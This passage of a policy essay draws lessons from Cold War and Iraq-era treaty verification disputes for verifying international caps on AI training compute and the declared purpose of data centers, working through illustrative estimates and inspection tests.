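Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

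The treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987) defines range differently for two kinds of missile. For a new type of ballistic missile, which coasts along an arc for most of its flight, range is the longest distance to which the owner has tested it. For a new cruise missile, which flies on wings like an aircraft, it is the farthest the missile could go "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion". A state therefore could not make a long-range cruise missile legal by flying it only short distances. But to work out that range, a monitor would need to know how much fuel the missile held and how fast it burned, and could not learn this from a short flight.

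The treaty also made an exception that let either side test ship- or air-launched cruise missiles from the ground, as long as the launcher was fixed, was used only for tests, and looked different from a military one.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. The fullest public account of the tests is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in late 2018. Coats said that Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Either series of tests alone could pass for lawful testing, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher. Coats said that Russia had finished the tests by 2015 and had since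 deployed several battalions of the missile.

Russia denied breaking the treaty. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reports that Russia first publicly acknowledged testing the 9M729 in November 2018, and accused Washington of inventing the charge to learn about Russian missiles. In January 2019, Russia invited foreign military attachés and reporters to a briefing where, according to TASS, Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers. He said this was 10 kilometers less than the range of the older 9M728, because a new warhead and control system had made the missile heavier. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), an analyst's account of the briefing, notes that the new missile was 0.53 meters longer and that a diagram showed virtually the same fuel tank and engine in both.

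This is physically plausible, since the same tank and engine would carry a heavier missile slightly less far. But a diagram is weak evidence of the size of a fuel tank, and a missile with a range of 480 kilometers would have needed roughly 4 percent more fuel to exceed the limit.

The two governments' disagreement was much larger than 4 percent, though, because they disputed which missile had flown from the fixed launcher. The long flights were legal if it was a ship-launched missile, but proved the violation if it was the 9M729. Coats acknowledged that the 9M729 closely resembles other missiles the same design bureau was developing, so they could conceivably have been confused.

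The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that the United States had given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies that made the missile. Russia never explained the long flights, which counts against it. But the United States kept its tracking data secret, so outsiders had to take its word that both launchers had fired the same missile. Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information to work out how the Americans had detected the missile. An innocent state would also ask for details, since it would need them to answer the charge.

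Russia made three accusations of its own. It said the United States was using banned types of missile as targets in missile-defense tests. It said American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift. It also objected to the Mk 41 launchers at a missile-defense base in Romania, because American ships use the Mk 41 to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the treaty allowed target missiles, that a drone that returns to base is not a missile, and that the launchers in Romania lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks. Better tracking of flights would not have settled the first two points, because the two sides hardly disputed the facts.

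The treaty's commission for such complaints met in November 2016 but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. VOA reported that the United States gave Russia until 2 February 2019 to destroy all its 9M729s. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August. Sixteen days later, it launched a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk 41 launcher, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometers. The test made Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania look more reasonable, although the Pentagon said those launchers had a different configuration.

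### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. From 31 March 1976, it limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defense secretary insisted on 150 (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

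Each side planned to monitor the other with distant seismometers. Analysts measured the magnitude *m* of the waves from a test and converted it into a yield *Y*, in kilotons, with a formula of this kind:

*m = a + b × log10(Y)*

The number *b* is about 0.75, and *a* depends on the rock that the waves pass through. If the waves from a site are stronger than the formula assumes by some offset in magnitude, the estimated yield is too high by a fixed factor:

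*estimated yield ÷ true yield = 10^(offset ÷ b)*

An offset of 0.3 gives 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 377.

| Offset in magnitude | Yield too high by a factor of | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 204 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 277 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 377 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 512 kilotons |

The Americans had based their formula on their own tests in Nevada and on French tests in the Sahara. In a 1988 study of seismic monitoring, the Office of Technology Assessment explained that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits seismic waves strongly. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada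 formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives the formulas that seismologists eventually settled on. Magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y* at Semipalatinsk and 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y* in Nevada, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.08, which in Nevada would indicate a yield of 467 kilotons.

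In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that seismic readings of Soviet nuclear tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests. The smaller correction reduced the chance of missing a violation but raised the chance of reporting one that had not happened. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 magnitude units, although 0.45 fitted the evidence at Semipalatinsk, a difference large enough to double a test's apparent yield.

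Some critics thought even this correction was a favor to Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid challenging the Soviet Union. Later data suggest that the correction did not favor Moscow, since it turned out to be too small.

In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The accompanying fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984) acknowledges that the evidence was ambiguous and that officials had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion", but still finds "a likely violation". It also says the two sides had agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. American officials repeated the charge for years and softened it only in 1990.

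After a proper correction, estimated yields could still exceed 150 kilotons for about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests. The Office of Technology Assessment showed that random error would produce this result even without cheating, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would be measured as slightly larger. When analysts treated American tests the same way, about as many had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh found that five large Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons even with the 0.45 correction. They thought the true correction might be larger, the formula might be slightly off, or the tests might have been a little over the limit.

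Officials also misdescribed the random error. They put the accuracy of seismic estimates at a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that nothing could stop the Soviets from occasionally testing at 300 kilotons or more. But a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less only about once in 40 times, and at 600 or more just as often.

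Calibration would have removed most of the bias. The treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from each distinct area of its test sites, but only after ratification. American senators hesitated to ratify a treaty they doubted anyone could verify. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

Reagan preferred the CORRTEX method, in which the bomb's shock wave crushes a cable in a nearby hole and instruments measure how fast the cable shortens. In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch its use on an American test. CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while the Soviet press reported that distant Soviet seismometers had given 140. The State Department said the test was within the limit.

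New protocols in 1990 let each side take measurements on site for tests above 50 kilotons and inspect those above 35. The treaty was finally ratified that December. By then, in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had ruled out any major Soviet violation. The committee found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches, and doubted that such breaches would have had any military purpose.

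Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who wanted to continue nuclear testing exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that supported a ban, so this is partly an advocate's account. But the seismologists' correction did not depend on anyone's view of a ban, and the government's later estimates moved toward that correction.

### Estimating training compute from outside

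Analysts can estimate a model's training compute from the hardware or from the model itself. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Union's science service, describes both methods. In simplified form, they are:

*compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization*

*compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

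Suppose a company declares a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 80 percent of the MIRI draft's 10^24 cap. It trained a model with 33 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens, using 256 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilization. Calculating the compute from the parameters and tokens gives about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, as does calculating it from the chips, training time and utilization.

A rival government might estimate the number of chips to within a factor of 1.25 from sales records, the training time to within 1.1 from the building's power use, and the utilization to within 1.3 from similar projects. These margins are illustrative. If the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 1.4.

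Analysts who rely on public information usually do worse. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that the best compute estimates in its database of AI models are within a factor of three of the truth, and that the most speculative are within a factor of about 30. Scher and colleagues note that they have confident estimates for only some of the models they chart, because developers publish so little.

The table shows what such errors would mean if they were purely random.

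| Accuracy of the estimate | Chance that a run at 80% of the cap seems to exceed it | Chance that a run at twice the cap seems to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.4, 95% of the time | 10% | under 0.01% |
| Factor of 2, 95% of the time (early yield estimates) | 26% | 2.5% |
| Factor of 3, 90% of the time (Epoch AI's best) | 37% | 15% |

With public data alone, a rival could wrongly suspect the company more than a third of the time.

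Compute estimates can also be biased in the way the yield estimates were. Analysts know most about how efficiently Nvidia chips run. If they assumed 40 percent utilization for a Chinese developer whose less familiar chips achieved only 25 percent, they would estimate its 8 × 10^23 FLOP run at 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP. They would overestimate all of that developer's runs in the same way, so observing more of them would not correct the error. As with explosions, the two sides could correct it by running an agreed job of known size on the chips and timing it.

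The formula based on the model can be wrong by much more. An analyst who entered all 671 billion of DeepSeek V3's parameters, instead of the 37 billion it uses for each token, would overestimate the training compute 18-fold. The number of training tokens is also hard to check, because it usually comes from the developer.

It is better to estimate training compute from both the chips and the finished model, because the two methods tend to go wrong for different reasons. But the estimates may disagree even if nobody has made a mistake. If the chips seem to have performed 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the finished model accounts for only 8 × 10^23, the company may have used the rest on work it did not think it had to declare.

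### Which operations count

Suppose inspectors now get the company's complete records. The declared run is accurate, but the records show other work as well. (The amounts are illustrative.)

The company's first attempt at the run became unstable after 30 percent of the planned work, and the engineers discarded it and started again. That attempt took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The company could argue that none of this compute went into the finished model. But the engineers learned from the attempt how to avoid the instability, and if failures were exempt, developers would have an incentive to label their experiments as failures. Counting failed attempts, however, might force a developer near the cap to abandon a model because of one crash.

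An older model with 100 billion parameters generated 1.5 trillion of the training tokens, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The European Union has already had to decide how to treat such work. Under its AI Act, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and the European Commission (2025) covers training compute in an annex to its guidelines for developers. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers have to include synthetic data generation as well as pretraining and fine-tuning. A broad rule is workable for the EU because exceeding the threshold only brings extra duties, and a developer may contest the classification. Under a treaty, the same rule could turn a lawful project into a violation.

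After the main training run, the company improved the model with reinforcement learning. The updates took 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating the answers used for them took 4.5 times as much, the same ratio as in INTELLECT-2. To an inspector, generating those answers looks like ordinary inference.

Suppose the older model that generated the training data was gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that when a developer distills a large model into a smaller one, the EU counts the original model's compute too. This prevents developers from escaping the rules by training a huge model and then shrinking it. But under this rule and a cap of 10^24 FLOP, every model distilled from gpt-oss-120B would be in violation, however small it was. If a hundred companies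 distilled gpt-oss-120B, its training compute would also be counted a hundred times, although the training happened only once.

Six months later, the company trains the finished model on recent news and code, using another 3 × 10^23 FLOP. This is far below the cap if it counts as a separate run, but it puts the model over the cap if it counts as a continuation of the first.

Negotiators faced a similar problem with nuclear explosions for digging canals and reservoirs, in which engineers might set off several charges at once. A companion treaty of 1976 allowed a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, as long as no charge exceeded 150 kilotons and the other side could measure each one. A compute treaty could likewise set one limit for each training run and another for the total compute used to make a model.

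| What the treaty counts | Total | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Declared run only | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | 80% |
| Declared run and reinforcement learning updates | 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 85% |
| Declared run and failed attempt | 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP | 104% |
| Declared run and all reinforcement learning | 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP | 108% |
| Declared run and synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 110% |
| Declared run and later training | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 110% |
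| All of the above | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 192% |
| Declared run and the teacher's own training | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 580% |

The company could therefore report in good faith a total of 80 percent of the cap, while its rival could use the same logs to calculate a total almost twice the cap.

The number format also affects the total. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones. If the treaty counts all operations equally, the declared run is at 80 percent of the cap in either format, but if it converts them into 16-bit equivalents by chip time, an 8-bit run would be at only 40 percent. Outsiders who count chips also have to guess the format. At 40 percent utilization, 256 H100s using 8-bit numbers for 90 days would perform 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what the company declared. A treaty that counted only floating-point operations would miss any training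 done with whole numbers.

Careful drafting could prevent most of these disputes, but it is harder for training compute than for missile range. The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile's range in one sentence, and the argument about the 9M729 was over how far the missile could fly, not what "range" meant. Range is a property of a finished missile, whereas a compute rule has to specify where in a model's development counting begins, and developers keep finding new ways to make models.

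### What carries over to a compute cap

Many developers will plan training runs just below a cap because they want the best model the rules allow, as happened with nuclear tests under the 150-kiloton limit. About half of the estimates for runs right at the cap will come out above it. To accuse no more than 5 percent of the developers at the cap, a monitor with factor-of-two accuracy would have to ignore any estimate below about 1.8 times the cap.

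An allowance for accidental breaches is less necessary for a limit on training compute than for the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear explosions, because a developer can stop a training run, unlike an explosion, when its counter reaches the limit.

One reassuring argument from the test ban applies poorly to compute. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a cheater could not exploit random error, because it could not predict whether a given test would be measured as too high or too low. But an AI developer knows its own chip utilization and can find out what outsiders assume. If they assume 40 percent and it reaches 55 percent, it can consistently do 1.4 times as much computation as they expect from the same chips.

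A single violation could also matter more under a limit on training compute than under a limit on nuclear tests. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted factor-of-two accuracy partly because one undetected test above the limit would have given the Soviets little military advantage, while a long series would have been detected. One forbidden training run produces a finished model, which the developer can copy as often as it likes.

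The largest difference is in what outsiders can measure themselves. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Their example is the INF Treaty, under which inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Seismometers around the world recorded every large Soviet test, so seismologists could apply a better correction to the recordings years later. With Russia's consent, outsiders could also have measured a 9M729's fuel tank or watched the missile fly until its fuel ran out. That would have established the range of that missile, but not which missile Russia had flown years earlier.

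A training run leaves no comparable record outside the data center, apart from its power use. Monitors can rerun it only if the developer has kept the data, the code, the software settings and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. With those, repeating the whole declared run would cost about $1.1 million at $2 per chip-hour, and repeating a random 1 percent would cost about $11,000. Without them, monitors could train a new model by the same method. If that worked, it would show that 8 × 10^23 FLOP was enough to produce such a model, but the developer might still have used more.

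A treaty could require developers to keep these records for several years, because storing them is cheap. At 16 bytes per parameter, a hundred checkpoints of this model would take up about 53 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

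## Disputes over what a facility is for

In a dispute over purpose, the parties agree on what a state has built or bought but disagree about what it is for. Better measurement helps less here than in disputes over numerical limits, because the parties already agree on the dimensions. Three such disputes ended differently. The Soviet Union eventually admitted that a radar in Siberia broke a treaty, American visitors to a suspected nuclear site in North Korea found empty tunnels, and tubes that American analysts took for parts of an Iraqi nuclear program turned out to be for rockets.

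### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. Each side could build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country might also direct interceptors toward incoming warheads, and so become the core of a nationwide defense. But the treaty allowed radars that track satellites to be built anywhere.

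In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report that called the site Abalakovo, records what analysts had learned within six months. The radar stood about 760 kilometers from the nearest border, and its antennas faced northeast across Siberia. The analysts thought its receiver was likely to be 86 meters high, the same as at three Soviet radars they had already identified as early-warning stations.

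The tilt of the antennas was also evidence of the radar's purpose. The Soviet Union's older satellite-tracking radars had antennas tilted at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, which together covered the whole sky. The new radar's antennas were all tilted at 20 degrees, like those of the early-warning radars. The analysts concluded that the new radar was for early warning and would fill a gap in Soviet coverage of the northeast.

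The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. This was possible, since a large early-warning radar can also track satellites. But the radar faced the one direction in which the early-warning network had a gap, which would have been an odd coincidence for a satellite tracker.

The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union had "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). A year later it dropped "almost certainly" and cited the radar's "siting, orientation and capability" (Reagan Library, 1985).

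Americans disagreed more about what the radar meant for missile defense. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* described it as a possible "battle manager" for interceptors across the Soviet Union. But *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that Robert Gates of the CIA had told Congress the radar was "potentially quite vulnerable", which led some analysts to doubt that it would suit a missile defense. A secret CIA study in June 1986 judged that the Soviets had built the radar to complete their early-warning network, and had put it inland to be near transport and save money. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) considers this account accurate. If so, the Soviet Union broke the rule for a less alarming reason than many Americans feared.

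Soviet officials knew that the radar was illegal. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, wrote in a December 1986 memo published by the National Security Archive that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Americans had heard the space-tracking explanation many times and still disputed it.

The government kept to that explanation for almost three more years. In September 1987 it let members of Congress, scientists and journalists visit the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. The visit was remarkably open, but the Americans already knew the radar's position and direction, and they continued to demand its destruction. Two months later, a Soviet policy paper in the National Security Archive, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, pointed to a new American radar in Greenland, outside American territory.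 According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, Moscow also offered to turn the Krasnoyarsk station into a space research center.

The dispute ended with an admission on 23 October 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman doubts this claim because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 policy paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that workers had begun to take the radar down by May 1990.

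The American case was strong because the treaty's rule covered location and direction, which a satellite can photograph, so Washington did not have to prove what Soviet planners intended. The Soviet defense relied on the exception for satellite tracking, which did depend on the facility's purpose.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea promised the United States it would freeze its plutonium program, based at Yongbyon. Building new reactors of the same type elsewhere would break the agreement. The United States soon became suspicious of Kumchang-ri, a mountain site about 40 kilometers from Yongbyon.

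According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines at the site as early as 1989. Analysts later learned that the military crew building it had also built Yongbyon. Some thought, based on the piles of excavated soil, that the tunnels could hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and that nearby dams and pipes would supply its cooling water.

The suspicion became public in August 1998, when The New York Times reported that thousands of workers were digging into the mountain. Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction* complained that the press largely ignored the Pentagon's denial that the story was accurate. A South Korean opposition lawmaker then predicted, according to FAS's *Kumchangni*, that the site would produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. He took the presence of elite engineers, electric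 wiring and a dam as proof of a nuclear purpose, but a large underground factory or military base might also have all of these.

Officials described the same evidence in different terms. On 19 November the American envoy, Charles Kartman, said that he and the South Korean government saw "compelling evidence" that the facility was meant for nuclear use. The next day a Seoul newspaper quoted South Korea's president, Kim Dae-jung, as saying that nobody had found conclusive evidence. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 23 November, 1998* (1998) reports both statements. On 21 November a White House (1998) briefing referred to suspicions "but not conclusive evidence".

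North Korea first said that the tunnels were for storing food, and demanded $300 million to let Americans see them. The Arms Control Association reports that North Korea later gave "national security" as the purpose while denying any nuclear connection. A government hiding an ordinary military base might also have changed its story, so the change was suspicious but not conclusive. The demand for money was no more informative, and Bill Clinton said that nobody could be sure whether it came from economic difficulties or a more aggressive policy.

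In March 1999 North Korea agreed to visits, and it later received 600,000 tons of food aid. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's report on the first visit, in May. Fourteen Americans spent most of three days at the site. They measured and filmed all the underground areas at the main complex and crossed them several times by routes they chose. Most of the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

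North Korea had had nine months since the newspaper story to remove anything incriminating, but it could not have changed the tunnels' size and layout as easily, so these provided the best evidence. American experts concluded that the space was unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor, particularly one like the reactor at Yongbyon, and poorly designed for reprocessing. They said North Korea could adapt it with "substantial modifications", and found only that the site did not violate the agreement "at present". A second team visited in May 2000 and found the same unfinished, empty tunnels, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

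The visits did not establish what the tunnels were for. NTI relays a defector's claim that they carried exhaust from a secret uranium mill 30 kilometers away, but the claim rests on one man's testimony and reached South Korea through a Chinese report. The Americans could reject the accusation without knowing the tunnels' purpose, because they had a good idea of what a reactor needs and could see that the tunnels lacked it.

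### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In March 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminum tubes. They obtained samples after a shipment was seized overseas. Everyone could measure the tubes, but Iraq said they were for 81-millimeter rockets, while the CIA thought they were rotors for uranium centrifuges.

The best evidence that the tubes were for rockets was available from the start. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry published in 2005, notes that in 1996 Iraq had declared to the IAEA a rocket that used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. The US Department of Energy circulated those dimensions in August 2001. A year later, the Army's experts on conventional weapons still advised that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. Their two main rocket analysts later said they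 had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. The CIA also rejected an officer's suggestion to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could have used the tubes in centrifuges. But tests at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory, indicated that centrifuges made with the tubes would work poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

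The CIA thought the tubes were too expensive and too precisely specified for rockets. Iraq had paid up to $17.50 each. An American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes without the tight specifications. The department also explained that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy someone else's design.

In October 2002 most U.S. intelligence agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. CIA analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a "cover story". They were wrong about the tubes, and their reasoning was also flawed. Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not that was true, so its saying so was not evidence for centrifuges. But the tubes exactly matched the declared rocket, which was much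 more likely if they were for rockets. If, for illustration, the match was 18 times more likely in that case, an analyst who began 80 percent sure of centrifuges should have ended at about 18 percent.

The analysts were initially suspicious because they had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear program was far larger than they had thought, and they did not want to be fooled again. The WMD Commission accepts that this suspicion was reasonable but says it "hardened into a presumption".

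Inspectors largely resolved the question before the war. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Its report, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, describes how inspectors obtained design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed the Iraqis involved. Engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and several committees had later tightened or changed them when the project stalled.

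After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of a centrifuge project that used the tubes and concluded that rockets were the best explanation. It also found that, shortly before the war, Iraq had accepted cruder, locally made tubes for the rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. The group attributed this inconsistency largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers' fear of their superiors, problems that can also affect the records of projects with nothing to hide.

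### The same tests applied to data centers

Analysts in these cases asked whether the location, orientation, size and secrecy of a project fitted its stated purpose. Size and orientation were the most useful, because they affect what a radar, a tunnel or a tube can physically do. Secrecy was a poor guide. North Korea and the Soviet Union routinely kept military sites secret, and Iraq had reason to hide its purchases even if they were only for rockets, because UN sanctions forbade them.

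Location is equally weak evidence of a data center's purpose. Companies build in remote places because land and electricity are cheap there. A chatbot's customers would hardly notice the distance, since a signal crosses a continent in a few hundredths of a second, while the answer takes several seconds to write.

The closest counterpart to a radar's orientation is where a data center's fastest links lead. Fast links to customers suggest that the facility runs a service, while fast links among all the chips suggest training. Even this clue is ambiguous, as are most others a monitor could check.

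| Feature | In a commercial service | In a large training run | What would favor one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | general-purpose AI chips run models well | the same chips train them | chips designed only for inference favor a service |
| Links between chips | a large model occupies dozens of chips, which need fast links | chips across the site combine their gradients | fast links across the whole site favor training |
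| Power | millions of users need hundreds of megawatts | so does a frontier model | a daily rise and fall favors a service |
| Cooling | densely packed chips need liquid cooling | the same chips need the same cooling | very little |
| Customers | they pay for most of the chips' time | the owner may sell spare time | bills that account for the work favor a service |
| Security | guards protect customers' data and the model | guards protect the model | very little |

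The overlap is partly deliberate. A developer may need most of its chips for training in the spring and for serving customers in the autumn, when the new model comes out, so it has reason to build a site that can do both. A cloud provider has even more reason, because it cannot know in advance what its customers will run and does not want to turn any of them away.

An operator can then switch a data center from inference to training with software alone. It stops the program that answers customers, loads a training program and the data, and starts the run, perhaps within hours. A satellite could not photograph the change. The Soviet Union would have had to rebuild its radar to turn it around, and North Korea would have had to carve out more rock and install a reactor at Kumchang-ri. Two visits to Kumchang-ri a year apart were therefore fairly reassuring. An inspector who found a data center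 running inference on Tuesday would learn little about what it would run on Wednesday.

A treaty could borrow the ABM Treaty's approach and regulate physical features, for example by forbidding site-wide fast links at any facility declared for inference. The links would then be a violation whatever the operator intended, and installing them later would take visible work. Honest companies would lose the flexibility to switch uses and would lobby for exceptions. An exception for sites that "only serve customers" would revive the dispute over what a site is for.

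### A gigawatt site with few visible customers

Suppose a company declares that a one-gigawatt data center serves a public chatbot. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the site could run about 700,000 H100s. The chatbot's model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. If the chips perform inference at a tenth of their peak speed, they should produce about 350 million tokens per second, or 30 trillion a day. (All the figures for this site are illustrative.)

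These answers would amount to only about 1.4 gigabytes per second as text. The monitor measures 70 megabytes per second of traffic leaving the site, a twentieth of that. The site draws close to full power day and night, and fast links connect all its chips.

The accuser's best case rests on several facts taken together. The chips are clearly working, since idle ones would draw much less power, but customers seem to receive only 5 percent of what the chips could produce. The company also spent about $2 billion, or $3,000 per chip, on a fast site-wide network, although inference, its declared business, needs fast links only within groups of chips. In 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the site could complete a training run of 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, about 2,200 times the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

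The operator can answer that its model reasons before it replies. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning for every 500 that the customer sees, the visible traffic will be about a twentieth of the total, as the monitor measured. The operator can also say that its discounted overnight document processing keeps the power draw steady, and that it bought a standard network because it may want to rent out the site, or apply for permission to train there, in a few years. These answers account for every observation, but a company hiding a training run would give the same ones. The monitor should therefore give them no more weight than Iraq's word about the rockets until it has seen some records.

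Bills would be the most useful records, because companies usually charge for hidden reasoning as well as visible text. At $1 per million tokens, the site's output should bring in about $30 million a day. The monitor could ask a sample of large customers, some of them in other countries, whether their accounts show the same usage and payments. A company could forge its own invoices, but it would struggle to forge its customers' bank records. If the bills covered only 5 percent of the expected output, the operator's explanation would fail. The chips might still be doing other permitted work, but the operator would have to show what it was.

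Inspectors could also ask the operator to switch off the links between groups of chips for a day. A chatbot service would continue almost as before, while an ordinary training run across the site would stop. A company might refuse only because it was worried about its customers, so the treaty should specify the test in advance. The result would be less conclusive if the service kept running, because training that synchronizes only occasionally could continue through the interruption, as could chips generating answers for reinforcement learning.

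The monitor could check what the site writes to storage for signs of training. Training a model with a trillion parameters produces checkpoints of about 16 terabytes each, which the developer saves regularly in case of a crash. An inference service mostly reads the same parameters repeatedly. If new parameters arrive from elsewhere every half hour, the site is probably helping to train a model, though a company that continually updates its product might show the same pattern with less frequent arrivals.

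If the bills matched the chips' work, the service kept running after losing its links, and the storage held no new checkpoints, these findings together would be strong evidence that the site was mainly a chatbot service. They would not show that it complied with a low cap, because even 2 percent of a site this large could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two days.

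## When a private act counts as a state's violation

Inspectors could prove that someone had trained a forbidden model in a data center and still be unable to show that a state had broken the agreement. Private companies own most AI chips and employ most of the people who know how to use them, so a monitor needs to know when the law treats a company's act, or a smuggler's, as the act of a state.

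### The general rules

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. International courts treat many of the Articles as customary law, which binds states even though the Articles are not a treaty. Unless states agree on different rules for a particular treaty, a state is not responsible for people's acts merely because they are its citizens or live on its territory. Four of the Articles describe the links to a state that would matter most in an AI dispute.

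| Article | Whose act counts as the state's | What the accuser must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
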